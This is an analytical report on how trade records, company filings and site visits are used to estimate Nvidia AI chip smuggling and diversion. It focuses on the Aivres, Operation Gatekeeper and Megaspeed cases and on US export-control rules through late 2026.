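When a record gives no quantity, analysts divide the declared value by a typical price. Court documents that The Wire China examined give the price of a batch of H100 baseboards. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025) for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a smuggler's sale of complete H100 servers. For the newer Blackwell chips, Tom's Hardware describes the 32 racks that Aivres sold to the Indonesian operator Indosat. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) covers a plan by the Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Aivres Blackwell systems in Malaysia for ByteDance.

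| Goods | Total price | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 H100 baseboards | $10.8 million | 480, if all were full | $22,500 |
| Servers with H100s | $120 million | 2,400 | $50,000 |
| 32 Blackwell racks for Indosat | about $100 million | 2,304 | about $43,000 |
| About 500 Blackwell systems for ByteDance | over $2.5 billion | about 36,000 | about $69,000 |

The server price is more than twice the baseboard price because a server also contains ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and because a smuggler adds a margin. The two Blackwell prices differ by 60%, perhaps because the larger project includes equipment that the smaller one didn't. An analyst who applies a server price to a shipment of baseboards will count fewer than half of its chips.

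Analysts next need to remove double counting. If a Taiwanese factory sends a server to India and an Indian distributor then sells it to a Malaysian company, the server can appear in India's import records, India's export records and Malaysia's import records. All Eyes on Wagner found A100s moving along this route. Analysts should count the server once, usually at the last place it arrived, and can match dates, weights and values to identify records of the same server. Serial numbers would confirm the match, but shipment records seldom include them.

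### The balance

An analyst can then compare what a company imported with what it later sent abroad and what somebody has found in its data centres:

unaccounted = imported − re-exported − located

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia imports $400 million of AI servers with eight chips each. If a server costs between $320,000 and $400,000, the company has bought 1,000 to 1,250 servers, or 8,000 to 10,000 chips. It has re-exported none, and visitors have counted 6,000 chips in its data halls. That leaves 2,000 to 4,000 chips unaccounted for.

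The result is very sensitive to the assumed price:

| Price per server | Chips imported | Chips located | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| $400,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| $500,000 | 6,400 | 6,000 | 400 |

Raising the price from $320,000 to $400,000 halves the gap, and raising it to $500,000 nearly eliminates it. If switches and cables made up $40 million of the imports, the original range of 2,000 to 4,000 would also fall, to between 1,200 and 3,000.

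If a gap remains after these checks, investigators have reason to ask the company for an inventory, but they do not yet have evidence of diversion. The missing servers might be in a warehouse waiting for electricity, in a second data centre that nobody visited, or back at the factory for repair. Some might have arrived after the visit. The company might also have sold them to a buyer in the same country, which would create no customs record. Evidence of diversion would be more direct, such as an export record for the same machines or one of their serial numbers found in Shenzhen.

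### Aivres and the $5.6 billion

The most ambitious published work of this kind concerns Aivres, a Californian server maker that formerly used the Inspur name. In a 2026 investigation summarised by Asia Times, The New York Times found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips. At the two Blackwell prices above, $3 billion would buy roughly 43,000 to 69,000 chips.

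Reporters compared thousands of shipment records with corporate documents and supply contracts, visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California, and interviewed more than a dozen officials, executives and analysts. The trade records alone could have shown that Aivres shipped the servers and which companies received them, but the reporters needed the other sources to find out who used the servers. They concluded that the users included ByteDance and Alibaba.

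Accounts of the investigation differ on where the servers ended up. Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* describes the servers going to Southeast Asia and then to China. Asia Times writes that they served Chinese customers, who could have used them over the internet while the servers stayed in Southeast Asia.

The same confusion appears in coverage of the racks that Indosat bought. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* says the chips made their way to China, although their Chinese user was renting them in Jakarta. Asia Times reports that *The Wall Street Journal* found some Aivres servers diverted into China, but gives no quantity. Without better evidence of onward shipment, the $5.6 billion is best treated as equipment in Southeast Asia, much of it serving Chinese companies.

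The figure may also overlap with other totals, so analysts should check before adding them together. Aivres was the main supplier to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with large imports of its own, according to the Malaysian records in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article.

### Who owns Aivres

In August 2023, five months after Inspur Group went on the Entity List, its listed subsidiary Inspur Electronic Information published an interim report that named Aivres Systems as its wholly owned American distributor. An earlier filing had used the name Inspur Systems for the same company. The annual report published in April 2024 mentioned neither Aivres nor any American operations, according to Asia Times.

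Who owned the business after that is less clear. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Inspur held a third of it, and *PC Gamer* says the stake was in Aivres's parent company. A columnist at the Chinese financial site Eastmoney calls Aivres a sister company of the listed Inspur firm, which would suggest that Inspur Group still controls it. Other Chinese commentators say the state-owned China Greatwall Technology Group now owns all of Aivres, but they cite no official announcement. WireScreen classifies Aivres as Inspur's subsidiary.

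The 2023 interim report is the strongest document on this list, but it is three years old. It is easier to establish that the business continued after the name change. According to Eastern Mirror, The New York Times found that Aivres kept the same offices and workforce.

### Whether the exports were legal

BIS added six more Inspur companies to the Entity List in March 2025, but not Aivres. Five were in China and one in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company.

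BIS tried to close gaps of this kind in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations. The rule would not have covered Aivres, because Inspur's one-third stake is below the threshold. The rule also applies only to foreign companies, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* points out, so it would not have covered Aivres, a Californian company, even if Inspur had owned all of it. BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

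The separate licence requirement for companies with a Chinese ultimate parent might still apply. Asia Times presents it as a new step that BIS took in May 2026, but BIS (2026) said in its guidance that month that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls from January 2025.

If Aivres has such a parent, a supplier would have needed a licence to deliver chips to it outside the United States, but not in California. The port of loading on a shipment record could therefore matter legally, because it shows whether the servers left from Oakland or from a factory in Taiwan.

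The most serious legal question is whether Aivres was buying for Inspur. American law forbids any company, anywhere, from buying restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted one. Shared staff and customers would support the claim that Aivres did so, but not prove it, because a former subsidiary can keep both and still do business on its own behalf. Four officials told The New York Times that the federal government had begun looking into Aivres, but that they did not know the status of the inquiry. As of late November 2026, the government had not accused Aivres of wrongdoing.

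Neither Inspur nor Aivres responded to The New York Times's requests for comment in October 2025. In response to the 2026 findings, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that Nvidia does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that help it comply with the rules.

After BIS extended its licence requirements in November 2026, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had received instructions to suspend deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Analysts will be able to test that report against import records. If the companies complied, the value of AI servers arriving in Malaysia should fall sharply from December 2026, after allowing for machines already in transit.

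### Fifty shipments to Hong Kong and China

In the same study as its work on university purchases, C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million.

This is less than a four-hundredth of the value of Aivres's exports, but it is better evidence of export violations because the records show restricted chips being shipped to China in years when BIS was refusing most applications to send them there. Outsiders can't check whether an individual shipment was licensed, but it is very unlikely that all 50 were.

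The average shipment was worth $268,000, less than the price of one eight-chip server in the example above. At $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 270 to 340 chips in total. If the goods were cards or baseboards, the total might be closer to 600. Some of the six shipments that All Eyes on Wagner found may be among the 50, since the routes and dates overlap, so adding the two findings together could count some shipments twice.

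As with the tenders, C4ADS could count only chips named in the records. A criminal case in Texas gives an idea of how much such a search can miss.

### Chips declared as adapters

In December 2025, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the results of an investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Both had pleaded not guilty by early March 2026, according to The Wire China.

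Prosecutors say export paperwork in the case described Nvidia chips as "adapters". A search of customs data for "Nvidia", "GPU" or "H100" would not find such a shipment. A search by tariff code might not find it either, because an exporter who gives a false description will probably give a code that matches it. The paperwork also misstated the recipients, so a search by company name would fail too.

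The balance formula also fails here. It can detect chips that a company declared honestly at import and that later went missing, but chips declared as adapters never enter the "imported" total, so they leave no gap.

Company records would not have revealed much more. Hao Global bought the chips from Lenovo, which told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer that falsified its identity and paperwork. Court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme. The sale was American revenue in Lenovo's books and in any figures based on them.

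The first purchase was the 60 baseboards in the price table, which cost $10.8 million and went to a company in Shenzhen. Their price was about 80% of the value of all 50 shipments that C4ADS found over three years. Agents learned of a later consignment from information about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, not from trade statistics.

Company records became useful once the court papers had named one intended buyer, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company owned on paper by one person, Wang Lei. The Wire China connected it to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company, because someone had registered Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address and one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described it as a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. The company register shows no ownership link, so the supplier may have misdescribed the legal relationship, but the two companies clearly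 worked together.

Yuan was co-chief executive of an American subsidiary of Beijing Asiacom, a data-centre company listed in Shenzhen. Asiacom named Shengda as a major supplier in its accounts as recently as 2022 but has since withheld suppliers' names, so an analyst who read only the latest report would have missed the connection.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

No one can calculate the total number of smuggled AI chips from customs records, because smuggling depends on keeping chips out of them. Researchers instead extrapolate from known cases. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In October 2023, they had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, even assuming a concerted effort.

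They multiply the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI, which borrowed part of the model, uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. For example, 75 sellers that each sold 1,600 chips would have sold 120,000 in total. Most of the uncertainty comes from the wide range for chips per seller.

Grunewald and Fist also found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertisers claimed to have stock equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in total. Grunewald and Fist regard the figure as patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have been advertising the same chips, and a seller may list chips that it only hopes to obtain.

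Epoch AI's newer estimate, from April 2026, also covers 2025. Epoch AI compares its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives the median number of chips for each estimate, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | based on CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
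| 2025 | not covered | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | not covered | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

Epoch AI's better-known figure of 660,000 measures the same trade in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed at 8-bit calculations relative to an H100. It is larger than the chip count of 466,000 because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s. Headlines that compare it with CNAS's 140,000 are comparing H100-equivalents over two years with chips over one year. For 2024 alone, counted in chips, the two median estimates differ by only about a quarter.

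Epoch AI estimated the trade from both the Chinese and the exporting side. For the Chinese side, it modelled sellers much as CNAS had and got a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. For the exporting side, it listed indictments and press investigations that allege diverted or missing chips, discounted them for error, and scaled them up for undetected cases, which gave 530,000. Its published estimate is a weighted blend of the two and would be about a third of all China's AI computing power.

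The agreement among the three estimates is less reassuring than it looks because they share sources and methods. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI adopted CNAS's assumptions about sellers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the about 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. One is an indictment of Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors specifically say that $510 million of those servers reached China. The other is Megaspeed, where the evidence is an unexplained balance of the kind calculated above. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips were diverted.

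The detection rate matters even more. If investigators and journalists have found 80% of smuggled chips, the 282,000 known H100-equivalents imply a total of about 350,000. If they have found 10%, the total is about 2.8 million. Epoch AI considers everything between those rates plausible and takes 25% as its median, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is lower than this division suggests because it also discounts the allegations. The guilty pleas and the Chinese resale market are independent evidence of a large illegal trade.

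The few hundred chips in C4ADS's 50 shipments are about 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025. A thorough search of the same kind could find ten times as many chips and barely change the estimate.

These estimates mostly exclude Aivres's exports, because Epoch AI counts only hardware that entered China, not servers abroad that Chinese companies rent. If each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, the $3 billion of Blackwell computers equals roughly 100,000 to 160,000 H100s. Aivres alone, which may not have broken any law, therefore exported the equivalent of 15% to 24% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025.

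## Megaspeed: ownership papers, import records and site visits compared

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought most of its servers from Aivres. Outsiders have compared more kinds of evidence in this case than in any other. They have company registrations, import records, partial counts from site visits and, since December 2026, a description of the company's internal contract files.

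American investigators have been examining whether Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China and whether it is in practice a Chinese company, despite being registered in Singapore. Chinese control would matter even if no chips left Malaysia, because the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries applies there too.

### The separation from 7Road

7Road is a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), 7Road split off its overseas business in Singapore in 2023, and that business then took the name Megaspeed. Megaspeed's managing director was Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, who had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road.

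Megaspeed removed her from that post in its corporate filings after eight months, but she seems to have kept running the company. The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026) describes her as still being chief executive in June 2025. The filings were therefore an unreliable record of who was in charge.

Megaspeed's ownership papers are not very informative. The company belongs to a shell company owned by James Tan, a Singaporean director who lives in Shanghai. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) names the parent as Swiftdata, presumably the same shell. A New York Times reporter who went to the shell's address found an accounting firm whose employees didn't know how to reach Tan. A human resources manager at Megaspeed said that Tan was never in the office,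 that most of the directors lived in China and that most of the clients were Chinese.

Many legitimate companies in Singapore use an accountant's address and a director who takes little part in the business. But a registered shareholder can hold shares for someone else, and a public register won't show this. Singapore requires companies to report who ultimately controls them, but only public agencies can see that information.

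Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed's sole owner and operator was a company based outside China with no Chinese shareholders. This matches the public ownership papers. The conclusion could be true of the registered shareholders even if the real owners were in China, though no public document shows that Tan holds his shares for anyone else.

C4ADS traced Megaspeed's structure and reported in September 2026 that the company has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. A tie might be a controlling stake, an earlier job or a shared investor, and only the first would make Megaspeed's parent Chinese. Better evidence of Chinese ownership would be a nominee agreement or bank records showing who paid for the shares.

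Where the directors are based could matter as much as who owns the shares. If they made the important decisions in Shanghai, an office in Singapore with two employees present on a weekday would be weak evidence that the company was headquartered in Singapore.

### Why $2 billion became $4.6 billion

The New York Times published the first public estimate of Megaspeed's imports, nearly $2 billion, in October 2025. It based the estimate on more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia products to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, between June 2024 and June 2025. About $1 billion of goods arrived in the first three months.

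According to one record from 27 June 2024, Aivres sent $25.4 million of servers with H800 chips by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Aivres may simply have been selling stock that its Chinese customers could no longer import after the October 2023 controls.

Two months later, Bloomberg put the total at at least $4.6 billion, covering 136,000 chips. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises Bloomberg's analysis, which used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from Megaspeed's launch in 2023 to November 2025.

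The longer period explains little of the difference. More than half of the hardware came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and most of the Blackwells had arrived by June 2025. The New York Times found that deliveries had stopped by late July. A better explanation is that Bloomberg counted more importers, since Megaspeed had subsidiaries in the region besides Speedmatrix. The two outlets also used different data services, which may have differed in which shipments they identified as containing Nvidia products.

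The $4.6 billion works out to about $33,800 per chip, a believable average for a mix of older chips and Blackwells, so the count has no obvious error. C4ADS gives the same total for 2022 to 2025, but it takes the figure from press reports, so it isn't a third count. The 2022 start date is also odd, because Megaspeed did not yet exist under that name.

In December 2026, Reuters reported a much larger figure, based on 110 internal contract approvals. According to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which republished the report, Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion (S$16.7 billion) of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. Some of the largest contracts involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba.

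| Amount | What it measures | Period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Speedmatrix's imports of restricted Nvidia products | June 2024 to June 2025 | Malaysian shipment records |
| At least $4.6 billion | Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware | 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records |
| $13.3 billion | Megaspeed's contracts | 2024 and 2025 | Internal approvals |
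| About $4.2 billion | Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies | Not published | A person familiar with the deals |

The difference between $13.3 billion and $4.6 billion doesn't measure missing hardware, because the approvals include customer deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as orders, and a company can approve an order that is never delivered. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) also warns against adding Apex's payments to the imports, because they were for services and may have helped pay for the same machines.

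### What Nvidia's staff saw

Bloomberg then compared the imports with inventory details that US officials had received. On visits to Megaspeed's data centres, Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips.

The size of the gap depends on whether "more than half" of the hardware refers to the number of chips or their value. Converting value into a number of chips requires a price, so the table uses the two Blackwell prices from the Indosat and ByteDance projects. It takes "a few thousand" as 5,000.

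| Meaning of "more than half" | Blackwells imported | Blackwells not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the 136,000 chips | over 68,000 | over 63,000 |
| Half of the value, at $43,000 per chip | over 53,000 | over 48,000 |
| Half of the value, at $69,000 per chip | over 33,000 | over 28,000 |

Under every interpretation, tens of thousands of Blackwells were outside the halls that Nvidia's staff had visited. The comparison does not cover older chips such as the H100, which have no published site count. Subtracting a few thousand from 136,000 would therefore exaggerate the gap.

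Nvidia's public position changed over three months. In October 2025 it told The New York Times that Megaspeed was "running a small commercial cloud" and that a visit that week had found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November it said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". By mid-December, according to Cryptopolitan, it had identified "substantially" all the products and planned to visit again.

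The word "substantially" allows for large exceptions. Even one per cent of 136,000 chips is 1,360, well above BIS's threshold of about 760 H200s. The word "small" is also hard to reconcile with the imports, because 136,000 chips would draw about 200 megawatts if they were all running. Much of the hardware was either idle or running somewhere else.

Nvidia has more information than outsiders and visited the sites, but it had a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong and has not published a count for each site. US officials later disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, four months before it described the company as an ordinary cloud operator. A seller can stop supplying a customer as a precaution without having found a violation, but people reading Nvidia's statements in 2025 would have wanted to know about the listing.

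### The presentation and the job advertisements

Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed had described its data centres differently to different people. In a 2024 Mandarin presentation for investors, the company claimed that the largest computing cluster belonging to an Nvidia cloud partner was in "a specific area", without naming a country. A Chinese company with the same branding, which claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia, advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai that involved working on restricted Nvidia chips.

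The vague wording is suspicious, since a company seeking investment would normally say where its best asset is. But the presentation dates from 2024, before the main Blackwell purchases in spring 2025, so it can't show where the missing Blackwells went. It might describe an earlier cluster or an exaggerated one.

The job advertisements are ambiguous too. Engineers in Shanghai can manage servers in Malaysia over the internet, so an advertisement for people who know a restricted chip isn't evidence that the chip is in Shanghai. The advertisement is better evidence that a business in China was closely involved in Megaspeed's operations, which is relevant to who controlled the company.

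### Could the chips have been in storage, or miscounted?

Counting errors could shrink the gap but probably not close it. Even if Bloomberg had counted every Blackwell twice, once in Malaysia and once in Indonesia, the lowest estimate would fall from about 33,000 to about 17,000, which is still several times what Nvidia's staff saw. An analyst could also mistake switches or spare parts for chips, but that error would have to be very large to explain the gap.

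Storage is more plausible. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when an American permit system for the region was due to begin. The government scrapped the system, but a buyer hurrying to beat the deadline could easily end up with more servers than its data centres could power or cool. Even the highest estimate, 68,000 chips, would fill about 950 racks the size of large refrigerators, which would fit in a single big warehouse.

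An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stored quantities matched the gap. Storage is therefore a possible explanation that Nvidia has not substantiated. Disclosing the quantities would do more to settle the question than anything now public.

Leaving chips in boxes is also expensive. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, a company with 60,000 idle Blackwells would forgo almost $800 million in revenue over six months. It might accept that loss, but only briefly, if its data centres were late.

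Stored equipment had already worried officials in September 2024, when a BIS official found Nvidia products still in boxes at Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. Some smugglers are known to show inspectors their hardware before shipping it elsewhere. But Megaspeed had begun receiving large shipments less than three months before the visit, so the unopened boxes are weak evidence of smuggling.

Some chips may have been at sites that Nvidia's staff had not yet visited. Cheong and Liang (2026) report in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. The internal approvals mention projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Megaspeed's website advertises only two data centres, with GB200 racks and H100 servers for rent. An analyst could use electricity contracts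 to test whether chips were at unvisited sites, since tens of thousands of running Blackwells need far more power than an ordinary office or factory.

The customs data show another batch of Blackwells reaching Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The list stops Nvidia's own sales, and perhaps its partners' new orders, but a server maker or reseller might still have delivered machines it already held. The entry could also record a transfer between two Megaspeed subsidiaries. If the goods were new deliveries, someone in the supply chain was still selling to the company.

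### What the evidence for diversion amounts to

None of the published records shows diversion, though it would explain the gap, the boxes and the evasive presentation. People familiar with the American inquiry told The New York Times in 2025 that officials suspected some chips had gone to China but lacked conclusive evidence. The approvals that Reuters reviewed do not show hardware reaching China either.

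The nearest thing to physical evidence came in November 2026, when Bloomberg reported on loan documents from the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai with links to Alice Huang. AiSeek's *Blackwell Chips Documented at Shanghai Data Center in Two Loan Filings* (2026) explains that Shanghai Shuoyao, which calls itself a service provider to Megaspeed, had pledged a GB300 rack with 72 Blackwell chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The reporters used a serial number in the filing and a public warranty database to identify the rack as one made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. A second company described a GB200 server at the same site.

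This is strong evidence that Blackwell hardware was in Shanghai, where it would have needed a US licence. The evidence linking it to Megaspeed's imports is much weaker. Most of the servers in Speedmatrix's records came from Aivres, not Gigabyte, and server makers did not begin delivering GB300 racks until July 2025. Most of Megaspeed's Blackwells had arrived by then, so the rack is unlikely to have come from those shipments. It could have come from the November batch or from a seller with no connection to Megaspeed.

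Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site, and Gigabyte would not name the first buyer. Even if the rack had come from Megaspeed, its 72 chips would be less than 0.3% of the smallest gap in the table. The serial number is still the best lead in the case, because Gigabyte's sales records would show who first bought the rack.

### Renting to Alibaba

According to Cryptopolitan, Megaspeed rented Nvidia capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites in Southeast Asia. This would explain why a new company wanted so many chips and who could have paid for them, but not why visitors couldn't find the chips, because a rented server stays in its data centre.

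In October 2025, nobody outside the company knew where Megaspeed had found billions of dollars. Corporate records have since explained much of this. Apex signed a services agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and prepaid up to about $474 million that June, according to Radar Digital's account of Bloomberg's reporting. On 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security. The $25.4 million shipment of H800 servers left Los Angeles nine days later. Cheong and Liang found that the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

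The internal approvals suggest that Apex later made much larger payments. One entry records a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, close to the $3.1 million that Indosat paid for a 72-chip rack. If each system is a 72-chip rack, the 615 systems would contain about 44,000 chips and the 440 about 32,000. The two totals may include some of the same chips, because both entries amend the same agreement.

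The matching prices also suggest that Apex's deposit covered the full cost of the hardware. That would make Alibaba look more like a buyer than an ordinary renter, which matters because since 2023 American rules have restricted shipments of chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies. But customers of new data centres often pay in advance, and a customer who has paid billions will want security in case the operator fails. Whether Megaspeed was buying for itself or for Alibaba depends on terms that are not public, such as who could decide where the servers went and who kept them when the agreement ended.

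Culper Research, an American short-seller, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, so its claims needed checking against other evidence. The pledge and the reported prepayments support the general outline of its account, but not any claim that the chips went to China. If anything, the pledge gave Apex a reason to keep track of the equipment, and Apex may hold the most useful inventory of it.

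The rental business has also become harder to continue lawfully since the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote access. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. Some of Alibaba's computing might qualify, but training a large general-purpose model would not.

### The Entity List rule of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reproduces the names and the main wording:

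- In Singapore: Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd., its parent Swiftdata, and Apex.
- In Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. ("PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, but BIS lists this one under Malaysia.)
- In Thailand: Megaspeed (Thailand).

BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias of both the main Singaporean company and the Thai one. This confirms the link to the old name but doesn't show that 7Road still owns or controls either company. BIS doesn't mention Alibaba in its entry for Apex.

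BIS will presume that it should refuse licences to supply these companies with anything covered by the EAR. Shipments already on their way on 23 November may still arrive until 23 December. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates for the machines they already run, as well as new chips. The listing doesn't in itself ban anyone from renting Megaspeed's computers.

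BIS acted because it saw a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing products. It did not say that any diversion had occurred, or identify any chips, sites or unauthorised users.

The cautious wording reflects a low legal threshold. Under the standard in the Federal Register (2025), officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has been involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, is involved in them, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They don't have to prove a past violation. The listing shows that several departments found the evidence worrying enough to act on, but neither the listing nor its wording establishes whether Megaspeed smuggled chips.

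Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and told Liang that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips" covered by US restrictions. Alibaba also promised to pursue all legal avenues. Its denial of diversion does not rule out that Apex paid for servers and rented them in Malaysia.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, including US export controls. 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, reports that the company told the Associated Press on 15 November that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation.

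No criminal charges have followed so far. The US Department of Justice confirmed on 17 November that it was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but announced no indictment. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. Bot Mutiny found none against Megaspeed by 24 November, and Reuters mentioned none when it described the internal records a week later. By December 2025, Singapore police had questioned Huang and restricted her travel but were no longer holding her. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026 that investigations into the company were continuing.

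## What disclosures can and cannot show about government knowledge and intent

The inquiries into Megaspeed are partly about what Nvidia and the US government knew. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, its chairman, Tim Scott, promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know why the government had let Huang put national security at risk, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

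Company disclosures can help to answer such questions, but people who cite them often mix up four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What it would mean for Megaspeed | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A company knew | Nvidia knew that Megaspeed was sending chips to China | Emails, internal warnings, a customer check that staff ignored |
| A government had the information | A US agency held records of Megaspeed's purchases | Export declarations, licence applications, inspection reports |
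| Officials understood it | Particular officials realised what the records implied | Memos, briefings, a decision that depended on the information |
| A government intended the result | Officials wanted Chinese companies to have the chips | A stated policy, instructions, a licence for that purpose |

In June 2024, Aivres flew $25.4 million of servers with H800 chips from Los Angeles to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Exporters have to declare shipments of that value to the US government, so if Aivres followed the rules, the government had a record of the servers before the plane left. But exporters file millions of declarations a year, so the record alone wouldn't show that any official read it, worked out who was behind the buyer, or wanted the servers to go there.

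### What counts as knowledge under the export rules

The EAR define knowledge more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include both certainty about a fact and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Enforcement officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, a guide for exporters by Carlson and Huneke, traces the wording to 1996 and says it targets wilful blindness. The Department of Commerce proposed a new definition in 2004, but the guide, written twenty years later, still quotes the old one.

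The definition sets no percentage for "high probability", so whether the standard is met depends largely on the circumstances. American anti-bribery law uses the same standard. In one bribery case, the evidence against a defendant included his awareness that corruption was pervasive in the country, press reports about his business partner, and the shell companies he had placed between the two.

Press reports about a customer can also add to what a chip seller knows. A server maker that supplied Megaspeed after October 2025, when The New York Times described the company's absent owner and Chinese clients, would find it harder to claim ignorance than one that supplied it in 2024. According to Carlson and Huneke, an exporter can still ship safely despite such warning signs if it investigates and establishes that nobody will evade the rules.

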